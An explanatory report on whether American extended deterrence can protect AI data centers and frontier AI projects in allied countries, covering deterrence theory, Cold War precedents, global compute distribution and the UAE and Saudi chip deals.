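# Extended deterrence and allies' AI: protecting data centers and frontier projects abroad

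## What does it mean to extend deterrence to AI?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that the attack will fail or bring more losses than gains. In extended deterrence, one state, the patron, discourages an attack on another country by threatening to respond on its behalf or by helping to defend it. Since the Second World War, the patron has usually been the United States. Companies are now building large AI data centers in allied countries, and some allies would like to develop advanced AI of their own. This raises the new questions of whether American promises of protection cover these data centers and projects, and whether a rival would believe them if they did.

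Japan is the familiar example of extended deterrence. It has no nuclear weapons and is near China, Russia and North Korea, which do. The United States promises to defend Japan, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, in the hope that none of the three will test the promise. This arrangement is usually called the nuclear umbrella. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes a passage describing how Japan left the nuclear threat to the Americans because of strong public antipathy to nuclear weapons at home.

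*Grand Strategy* (2025), a primer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, treats punishment and denial as the main types of deterrence, and a patron can use either to protect an ally. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to make the attacker suffer afterwards. In Japan's case, the threat is an American strike on whoever struck Tokyo. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed, with missile interceptors, ships and troops in or near the country. According to The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), small states have favored denial, though a great power can also use it on behalf of weaker allies. The essay distinguishes denial from a tripwire, a small force that the patron puts in harm's way so that an attack on the ally also hits the patron and triggers retaliation.

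The two methods differ once deterrence has failed. An interceptor that did not deter a missile attack can still shoot the missile down, whereas a patron whose threat of punishment was ignored must decide whether to carry it out. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) proposed criteria for balancing deterring attacks and defending against them. A patron protecting an ally's data center faces the same choice. It can threaten any country that launches drones at the site, or pay for air defenses around it.

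Attackers can reach an AI data center with drones, through its network, or through its staff. The relevant kind of deterrence is therefore what RAND, the American policy research organization, calls cross-domain deterrence, in which an opponent sees no reason to start or escalate a conflict in any domain of warfare, including space and cyberspace.

### What a large AI data center is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures the physical inputs to AI, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings with a common hardware owner or operator that run chips specialized for AI. People in the field call these chips and the data centers that house them "compute."

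Training builds a model. Chips process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a leading model took around 100 septillion calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) on hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests and takes something like 100 trillion calculations per answer. On those figures, one training run takes as much calculation as a trillion answers. Companies also spend many times as much compute on experiments and dead ends as on the final run.

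Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that training can happen almost anywhere, but that inference benefits from sites near users because delay matters more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* questions the claim about inference. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and roughly four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Self-driving cars and some games may need closer sites, but these figures support Epoch AI's view for chatbots. If that view is right, companies build abroad mostly for other reasons, such as available power, fast construction, willing investors and governments that want the machines under their own laws.

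Power is the scarce input for large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon and Anthropic's shared site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest as of November, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, and a typical nuclear power plant produces about 1,000. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so these figures go out of date quickly.

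### Why such a site is valuable and hard to hide

Most of a data center's cost is in its chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Replacing them takes more than money, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*).

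A model's weights may be worth more than the data center that houses them. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. The owner still has its copy, so it may not notice the theft, whereas it would notice a bombing.

An attacker could also target the supporting machinery instead of the chips. Brookings warns that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline. In North America, the wait for a large transformer now averages more than two years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A cheap attack on the right component could therefore idle a very expensive site for a long time, unless the operator keeps spares.

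The largest AI data centers are nearly impossible to hide. Chips work best packed tightly together, and a standard cabinet of 72 draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. All of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Thousands of construction workers also know where the site is. Epoch AI therefore considers the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb, a poor one.

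This visibility has limits. In September 2026 Epoch AI's public tracker covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, and sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find. Even when satellite photographs show a site, outsiders often cannot tell whose models it runs, or whether it is training models or answering requests. A rival picking a target, or a patron deciding which sites deserve air defenses, would therefore know much more about where the sites are than about what they are used for.

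### Where the world's compute sits

The commonly quoted figure for the American share of the world's AI compute is about 75 percent. It comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, measured by performance, which gave China 15 percent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5 percent for the same year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower American figure is not evidence of decline, since one study counted clusters and the other tracked shipments. Because the two methods have different blind spots, their similar results make the estimate of the American share more credible.

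China's share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

On the customs-based estimate, all other countries, including those in Europe and the Gulf, Japan, South Korea and India, together have about 18 percent of world compute. The United States has not promised to defend all of them, so the sites that extended deterrence might cover hold only a small share of the total. Their capacity is still growing fast in absolute terms. Stanford HAI estimates total capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

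Location is also distinct from ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. Location also doesn't determine who uses the machines, because customers can rent many of them remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make the same distinction between location and ownership for the whole industry. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control.

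### What a patron might protect, and from what

"Protecting allies' AI" can therefore mean at least three different things.

A patron might protect its own companies' data centers abroad. The clearest example is Amazon's sites in the Gulf, which are American property on a host country's territory. The host can tax and inspect the operator and may be able to compel it to hand over data, but it does not automatically control the models that run there.

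A patron might instead protect data centers that an ally owns and fills with American chips. The European Commission's planned AI "Gigafactories", large publicly supported clusters, would probably be of this kind, since Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of world compute and Google and Amazon for much of the rest. As of June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, nobody had started building one. If an enemy destroyed such a site, the ally would bear the loss, and the American stake would be limited to chips already sold.

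The remaining possibility is an ally's own frontier project, an effort to build AI as capable as the best in the world. The ally would want to protect both its facilities and its freedom to continue the project, which a rival, or the patron, might prefer to stop. This case is still largely hypothetical, partly because of the electricity required. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generation, but 25 percent of Japan's, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. An ally could attempt one frontier project with far less electricity, but all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

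One danger is armed attack by a regional enemy, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Another is preventive sabotage, in which a great power disables a rival's AI project before it yields a decisive advantage. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of such sabotage.

Theft can involve model weights or chips. The best evidence concerns chips, and most of it describes smuggling by buyers and resellers, with few break-ins. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites a separate estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, but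 both put the total in the hundreds of thousands. To address the problem, Washington attaches security conditions to chip sales, such as limits on Chinese technology at the site. These conditions protect the chips but do not commit the United States to defending the host country.

The last danger comes from the patron itself. If a country depends on foreign compute, its provider may slow or cut access in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and changes in company policy among the possible causes. Owning the data center only partly solves this problem, because a model running on local machines falls behind without updates from its developer.

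| What needs protecting | Armed attack by a regional enemy | Preventive sabotage by a great power | Theft of weights or chips | Withdrawal of access by the patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patron's own companies' sites abroad | Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in March 2026 | A rival sets back American AI without touching American soil | American weights leak through a foreign site's staff or network | The company pulls out, or Washington orders it to, and the host loses the service |
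| An ally's sites with American chips | The ally loses its property; the direct American loss is small | A rival aims at whoever rents the machines | Resellers divert chips to China | Washington stops new chips, or a company stops model updates |
| An ally's own frontier project | An enemy hits a national asset in which Americans may own nothing | A rival fears the lead the project might bring | The ally loses weights it paid to create | Washington refuses the chips the project needs |

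Deterrence suits some of these dangers better than others. Armed attack is closest to what the nuclear umbrella covers, because the damage is visible and the victim can usually identify the attacker. Sabotage and theft may leave no clear culprit to punish, so preventing them depends mostly on denial through vetted staff, secure networks and guarded hardware. The umbrella is no use against withdrawal, because the threat comes from the patron itself. Even against armed attack, the promise deters only a rival who thinks the patron would fight for a building in another country, which is hard to believe for reasons that go back to the early Cold War.

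## Why is a promise to defend an ally hard to believe?

A promise to defend an ally is harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own territory. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that threats to defend the homeland are credible even if nobody voices them, while a government has to work to make its threats about everything "abroad" credible. Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes a companion passage in which Schelling explains that military strength alone is not enough. Persuading others that a government would fight abroad at great cost also requires "projecting intentions", and the government must have those intentions before it can project them.

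President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted the American promise to defend Europe. On May 31, 1961, he asked President Kennedy, who was visiting Paris, whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". In the late 1940s the promise had carried little risk for American cities, because the Soviet Union had no good means of striking them. By 1961 Soviet bombers and missiles could reach them, and a president who used nuclear weapons to save Paris might lose New York. Kennedy also treated the alliance as open to change. In another talk during the visit, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), he asked how to make NATO stronger, or what other instrument might serve the common defense better.

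France had tested its own bomb the year before, and it left NATO's military command in 1966. Gasser lists fear of a return to American isolationism among the reasons France and Britain built nuclear weapons. Strategists went on asking de Gaulle's question about other pairs of cities, such as Bonn and Boston.

### The attacker's bet and the patron's choice

De Gaulle asked what an American president would do. Deterrence depends on what a rival thinks the president would do, so it helps to write the two down separately.

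Call the rival's gain from an attack that nobody answers G, the damage it expects from a response D, and the chance it gives to a response q. If it attacks, it gets G for certain and suffers D with probability q, so on average it ends up with G − q × D. The threat deters the rival when this figure is below zero, or in other words when

q × D > G.

Suppose the rival's gain from attacking, G, is 10 and the damage it would suffer from a response, D, is 100. The rival is then deterred if it believes the chance of a response is above 10 percent. At 15 percent it expects 15 of damage and does not attack, but at 5 percent it expects only 5 and attacks. So the rival may think a response quite unlikely and still hold back, if the damage would be great enough.

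The formula simplifies the model that Huth and Russett (1984) tested on historical crises in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* They concede that few if any leaders put firm numbers on such decisions, and claim only that a rational leader must do something roughly like this. Their model also counts what the attacker expects if it does nothing. If a government expects waiting to leave it 5 units worse off, it will hold back only if it thinks the chance of a response is above 15 percent. Defenses around the target lower G. If interceptors would stop three drones out of four, G falls to 2.5, and believing the chance of a response is just over 2.5 percent is enough to deter the attacker.

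The patron compares different things. It responds when

V + R > F,

where V is what the ally is worth to it, R is the cost of breaking its word and F is the cost of fighting. R is mostly a matter of other audiences, such as allies who would stop relying on the patron and rivals who would try their luck elsewhere. With V at 30 and R at 20, the patron fights if the war would cost it 40 and stays out if the war would cost 60. An enemy with nuclear weapons can push F into the hundreds or thousands. Nobody in Washington thought Paris worthless; de Gaulle's point was that New York was on the other side of the scale.

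A patron may sensibly make a promise that would fail this test, because if the promise works, the patron never has to keep it. Huth and Russett observe that much of deterrence consists of committing to acts that one might later not want to carry out. The rival knows this and discounts the promise accordingly. It cannot see V or R, so it has to guess at them from treaties, troops, speeches and trade. Its q is its guess at whether V + R exceeds F.

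The nuclear umbrella is hard to believe in because a more destructive response is usually also more dangerous for the patron, so raising D lowers q. With G still at 10, a conventional air strike that would do 30 of damage, and that the rival thinks is 60 percent likely, has an expected damage of 18 and deters. A nuclear strike that would do 1,000 of damage, but that the rival thinks is only 0.5 percent likely, has an expected damage of 5 and does not deter. If the rival put that chance at 2 percent, the expected damage would be 20 and the nuclear threat would work. Nobody can measure whether a foreign leader puts the chance at 0.5 percent or 2 percent, which is one reason the argument about the umbrella has gone on for so long.

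The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Gasser quotes, argue that once both sides have arsenals that can survive a first strike, a threat to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack on an ally looks irrational. Schelling's answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was that a patron only has to join a fight that might get out of hand, not deliberately choose nuclear war. Such a fight carries some risk of nuclear war whatever the president intends, so q can stay above zero even when F is far larger than V + R.

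All of these quantities are smaller for a data center. Losing one does not threaten the ally's survival, so V is modest, and the patron's decision depends on whether it has promised to defend the site and whether it can respond without much risk or loss. A nuclear response would be absurd. A threat to strike the drone factory or launch sites might be believable, and it might be enough to deter a regional enemy, whose gain from wrecking a data center is also modest.

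### Entrapment and abandonment

Patrons have a reason to keep their promises vague. Snyder (1984) gave the standard account of it in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, using two terms he credited to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment means that an ally leaves the alliance or withholds its support when the other needs it. Entrapment means being dragged into an ally's war over interests one does not share, or shares only in part. Reducing one of these risks tends to increase the other. Firm support calms an ally's fear of abandonment, but the ally may then pick fights it would otherwise have avoided. Holding back restrains the ally but may also drive it away.

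Snyder added that a firm, explicit commitment gives a state more leverage over its enemy but less bargaining power over its ally than a weak, ambiguous one. A patron that announces an unconditional promise raises R, and with it q, but gives up some control over when it will have to fight. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany. On Snyder's account, he could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried.

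Snyder thought the dilemma was milder during the Cold War. The United States needed Western Europe to contain the Soviet Union, so the Europeans could quarrel with Washington without much fear of losing its protection. He expected it to be worse in a world with several great powers, which is closer to today's world.

Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* that weaker allies often fear both abandonment by their protector and entrapment in its wars. They fear both more than the stronger partner does, because they can neither stop their protector from starting a war nor easily escape the consequences. In the late 1950s, Japan worried that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and the security treaty gave Tokyo no say in the matter. Peh and colleagues also doubt that entrapment is much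 of a problem for the stronger partner, which can usually refuse to join an ally's war. If they are right, how much the United States needs to worry about being dragged into such a war depends partly on how much it chooses to promise.

States do sometimes abandon their allies outright, though historians can argue about the examples. Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, names France's failure to help Russia in its war with Japan in 1904–05 and, more doubtfully, the failure of the Rio Pact, a treaty among states of the Americas, to help Argentina in 1982. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably desert its ally if it reasonably believes that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot lower the risk by making its concerns known. Many people would find that a reasonable moral rule, but it is a problem for deterrence, because a rival can hope to pick a quarrel in which the patron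 will blame the ally.

### Why allies need more convincing than enemies

Denis Healey, Britain's defense minister in the late 1960s, estimated that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Strategists still quote the formula. Healey didn't measure either figure, but the logic holds. If G is 10 and a nuclear D is 1,000, an attacker is deterred when it believes the chance of retaliation is just over 1 percent, so 5 percent leaves a wide margin. For an ally, the same 5 percent means a 95 percent chance of facing the attack alone. The ally also has more to lose than the attacker has to gain, since even a patron that keeps its word arrives after the first bombs have fallen.

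Gasser therefore distinguishes deterrence, which addresses the enemy, from assurance, which addresses the ally. An ally may feel unprotected even when its enemy has no intention of attacking. Luebkemeier (2025) adds a third audience, the patron, which must find the commitment tolerable. Luebkemeier writes that in NATO's history it has sometimes been harder to find a promise that both reassured the partner and suited the patron than to find one that the adversary believed. Luebkemeier also prefers "commitment" to "guarantee" because a nuclear state will always put the defense of its own territory first.

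### How Cold War governments tried to raise the odds

The United States tried many ways to make its promise more believable during the Cold War. The simplest was to station American troops in Europe as a tripwire. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) argues that lasting deployments on an ally's territory signal a commitment, while forces kept nearby leave a rival unsure of that commitment.

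Washington also moved nuclear weapons to the front. They arrived in Europe in 1954, and by 1966 more than 7,000 were there, according to Creedon (2026), in *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*. About 1,000 were in South Korea at the peak. A weapon close to the fighting gives the president an option short of attacking Moscow, which lowers F. A Soviet commander also could not be sure that it would stay unused as his tanks approached. The United States authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Gasser judges that few people found the nuclear promise credible before such measures.

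Nuclear sharing let allies take part in nuclear defense without owning the weapons. Several NATO countries provided bases and guards, and in wartime their aircraft would have carried American bombs. Americans kept custody of the bombs, and according to Gasser, releasing them required the authority of both the American president and NATO's governing council. Creedon recounts that some members of Congress still thought putting American bombs on allied aircraft meant losing control of them. Control was also shared over the "dual-key" missiles of the late 1950s. Britain, for example, hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key.

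A second key, however, only gave Britain a veto. Britain was protected against entrapment because the Americans could not fire those missiles from British soil without its consent, but an American president could still abandon Britain by declining to turn the other key. The Multilateral Force, the most ambitious scheme, had the same weakness. Washington promoted it in the early 1960s as a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, with sailors from several NATO countries on each ship. West Germany liked the idea, France rejected it and Britain was lukewarm. Since the United States intended to keep a veto over firing, the fleet would have depended on the same president whose resolve the Europeans doubted. President Johnson let the plan lapse at the end of 1964.

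Joint planning replaced it. From 1966, allied defense ministers met with the Americans in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group to discuss how and when the alliance might use nuclear weapons. France stayed out. The group gave the allies information and some influence over doctrine, which probably met their needs better than another missile would have.

These arrangements were also meant to limit the number of nuclear powers. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15, 20 or even 25 by the 1970s. Gasser describes the umbrella as a bargain in which allies gave up the idea of their own arsenals in exchange for a credible American promise to defend them. The main exception was Britain, with which Washington agreed in 1958 to share nuclear weapons technology. An ally considering its own frontier AI project today would face a similar choice between building one and relying on the United States.

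American nuclear weapons rarely, if ever, made a lasting difference to European leaders' anxiety, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2009) review of gravity bombs, nuclear artillery, Thor, Jupiter and Pershing missiles, and ground-launched cruise missiles. The Pershing and cruise missiles also caused a bitter dispute in the 1980s. Sorg's dissertation on American nuclear deployments finds that where the weapons went fits the aim of assuring allies but not the aim of deterring their enemies. Together, the two findings suggest that Washington deployed the weapons largely to reassure its allies, with little success.

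### What the statistical studies found

To find out which promises to protect another state have worked, the political scientists Huth and Russett compared 54 crises between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the target. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the target and when the local military balance favored the defender. A formal alliance, the defender's nuclear weapons, the overall strategic balance and the defender's firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference.

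Once deterrence had failed, only an alliance with the state under attack and that state's military value were associated with the defender going to war. So R and V do seem to affect whether patrons fight, but in these crises a treaty did not make attackers back down.

Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, analyzed 58 cases using probit, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Deterrence was more likely to succeed when the defender could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory, which is evidence for deterrence by denial. A policy of reciprocity, answering firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions, also helped. A record of backing down, or of intransigence, made failure more likely. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the 1984 study, in which past behavior did not matter. Both samples are small, and their totals differ by only four cases.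 Huth and Russett report that their estimate for the local military balance changes markedly if they leave out Vietnam.

Signorino and Tarar (2006) questioned the method and used a statistical model in which the attacker anticipates the defender's choice. They found that nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers and trade all influence the decisions, which contradicts many of Huth and Russett's results. Many of these factors first help deterrence as they increase and then hurt it, or the reverse.

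A more serious problem is how the cases were selected. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* uses the same 58, which go back to 1885, and calls them cases of "extended immediate deterrence", meaning that the attacker was already making threats. A rival convinced by the patron's promise would not have started a crisis, so it would not be in the sample. The data therefore over-represent attackers who knew of the alliance and pressed on anyway, and it is not surprising that the alliance makes little difference among them.

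*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser 2014) distinguishes two ways a state can show that it means a promise to defend an ally. It can tie its hands by making a public promise that would be damaging to break, or it can sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on a foreign base. The paper uses data on nuclear weapons that states stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000. Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks, but stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory added nothing to the effect. Governments may have put the weapons where the danger was greatest, which would hide some of their benefit, but the result agrees with what Carnegie and Sorg found about the hardware from the allies' side.

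The studies' findings are more compatible than they first appear. A public alliance with a nuclear power probably prevents some attacks from being considered at all. Once a rival has decided to test the promise, local defenses and real ties between patron and ally seem to matter more. An American data center in a host country adds to the economic ties, but one facility is small compared with the overall trade relationship that Huth and Russett measured.

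### The umbrella in 2025 and 2026

Gasser lists more than 30 countries with formal American nuclear guarantees, namely the members of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. No Gulf state is among them. Gasser's main worry is that the United States built its forces to win a war against one major nuclear power and now faces two. Russia remains its nuclear equal, and China, which had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024, will probably have over 1,000 by 2030. In a war with one of them, the United States might have to leave the other theater to its allies or rely more on nuclear threats there. Gasser considers shrinking the commitments, extending them to more countries or carrying on as before, and recommends that allies supply more of the forces.

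The political doubts have grown faster than the military ones. Wilton Park's *Europe's nuclear future* (2026), a report on a September 2025 conference, concludes that recent American and Russian policy has significantly affected the credibility of extended deterrence in Europe. Lawrence Freedman, the British historian of strategy, points to President Trump's press conference with the British prime minister in February 2025. Trump supported Article 5, NATO's mutual defense clause, but added, "I don't think we're going to have any reason for it." Freedman writes that Europeans chose to take the statement at face value, but it gave them little idea of what Trump would do in an emergency. Such remarks may also influence rivals. Gasser cites a 2018 study by Roseanne McManus, who found that rivals were less likely to target an American ally when individual US leaders had visibly committed themselves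 to it.

Creedon, a former senior official in the US nuclear weapons program, finds very little about nuclear deterrence in the new National Defense Strategy. The strategy calls for European allies to take primary responsibility for their own conventional defense, with "critical but more limited" American support. Creedon reads this as leaving the nuclear promise intact, and Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO ministers in Brussels that it was. For South Korea, the strategy applies the same phrase to deterring North Korea in general, not just to conventional defense, and Creedon hopes nobody in Seoul takes it as an invitation to build nuclear weapons.

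The weapons themselves are in better shape. The United States finished producing a modernized bomb, the B61-12, in 2024 after ten years and about $10 billion. It has deployed the bomb to Europe, where host countries are switching to F-35s that can carry it. A sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, intended mainly for the Indo-Pacific, is due by 2032.

Allies are hedging against doubts about the American promise. Britain is rejoining the NATO mission in which allied aircraft carry American nuclear bombs, and in July 2025 it signed the Northwood agreement on nuclear cooperation with France. In March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France might temporarily deploy parts of its nuclear air force to allied countries. A French promise to defend Poland would face the same doubts as an American one, and France has a much smaller arsenal to back it.

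In July 2026 NATO leaders reaffirmed their "ironclad commitment" to collective defense. A witness before the UK Parliament advised reading this alongside American officials' talk of "NATO 3.0", which some take to mean that Europeans will have to do more of the work. *NATO 3.0*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how American officials are cutting conventional forces in Europe while insisting that the nuclear guarantee stands. RUSI considers Washington's refusal to rule out force over Greenland, which belongs to a NATO member, among the most damaging things for trust. For an ally worried about drones over a data center, the cuts matter more than the nuclear assurances, because a rival would find only a conventional American response believable.

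## What did Gulf states get for hosting American AI?

Gulf governments have agreed to host some of the largest American AI sites abroad, though no Gulf state has a mutual defense treaty with the United States like Japan's. In return, they are getting advanced chips that Washington used to ration, on security conditions that Washington sets and can tighten. American promises to defend these countries are in other documents and vary greatly in strength.

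### The Emirati bargain

The largest deal is with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the two governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with nearly five times the capacity of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, will build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use its computing power.

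The campus's first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), an essay critical of the region's ties to Silicon Valley, describes it as a joint venture of OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington expected the campus to have 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* now gives 500 megawatts for the same year. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026.

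The number of chips is less certain. The figure most often repeated is 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* attributes it to unnamed sources who told Reuters that Washington might allow that many. *Nvidia in the Gulf* treats it as a permission already granted, but the official statements of May 2025 contain no such number. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gave an official quantity, announcing that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In standard AI cabinets, those chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt.

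In July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, went much further. Its Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE off two lists of countries that face extra restrictions, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into a favored group. The Emirati government and eight American companies operating there (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) can now import advanced AI chips without a license.

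G42 and its affiliate Core42 have the same privilege, but only until April 6, 2027. They will then have to apply to keep it unless they have "become U.S. companies," a phrase the rule does not define. Emirati state-owned corporations must also apply, because the government's approval does not cover them. The bureau issued the rule without a public comment period, as export control law allows, and could presumably reverse it the same way.

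The UAE had to distance itself from Chinese technology to get this far. During the Biden administration, Commerce officials persuaded G42 to sell its holdings in Chinese technology firms and remove Huawei chips from its AI data centers. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under an agreement that the US and UAE governments helped shape, covering cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The break was only partial. According to *Nvidia in the Gulf*, G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to another Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, and the UAE still works with China on 5G networks, drones and military technology. Al Otaiba insists that the country is "not hedging", but *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Gulf states still are.

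The UAE also agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Taken literally, the pledge would commit Emirati investors to matching a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with another 5 gigawatts in the United States. It is part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment program that also covers energy, semiconductors and manufacturing.

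These totals warrant some caution because the program averages $140 billion a year, while the same fact sheet puts all Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023 at $35 billion. The July 2026 rule values that investment at over $1 trillion, which probably includes pledges.

### What the security conditions protect

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, praised the May 2025 agreement for its "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of U.S. technology". Here "security guarantees" means Emirati promises to the United States about chips. Al Otaiba wrote that approved Emirati organizations must follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, undergo regular audits and accept oversight by both governments. The two governments also promised to verify customers' identities more strictly.

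G42 is testing a system that uses cryptography to track the work on its chips, so that American partners can see who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called the system voluntary, but other conditions are part of the licenses. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that the license for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricted access by staff from embargoed countries or blacklisted organizations.

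*Silicon Statecraft* favors such conditions because they give Washington lasting influence over its partners. American officials can audit the sites and revoke access to chips or models. The article also recommends contracts that automatically cut a partner's computing quota if a banned supplier is involved with the system. Under these terms, Washington could cut off machines the host has paid for. The article also notes that these arrangements "are not treaties". The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) lists a joint working group, American security standards and easier Emirati investment in the United States, but nothing about defending the campus.

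### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia created its national AI company, Humain, under its sovereign wealth fund in May 2025. In November, Humain got the same allowance as G42, up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. An agreement with Nvidia allows it to buy up to 600,000 processors over three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034, according to *Nvidia in the Gulf*. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a 2-gigawatt cluster with the startup Luma AI and a data center with AMD and Cisco that would grow from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt. The November license covered only a small part of these announced plans.

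The Saudis paid mostly in investment pledges. They promised $600 billion in May 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025) and raised that to almost $1 trillion in November. The November package included a memorandum on AI that offers the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership*, 2025).

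The US and Saudi foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership the same week. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes the State Department's list of its contents, which includes advanced chips, AI infrastructure and investment. The ministers' joint statement, published in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, describes deepening "shared security commitments" as an aim of an economic security partnership. Saudi Arabia still uses Chinese technology. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centers in Dammam.

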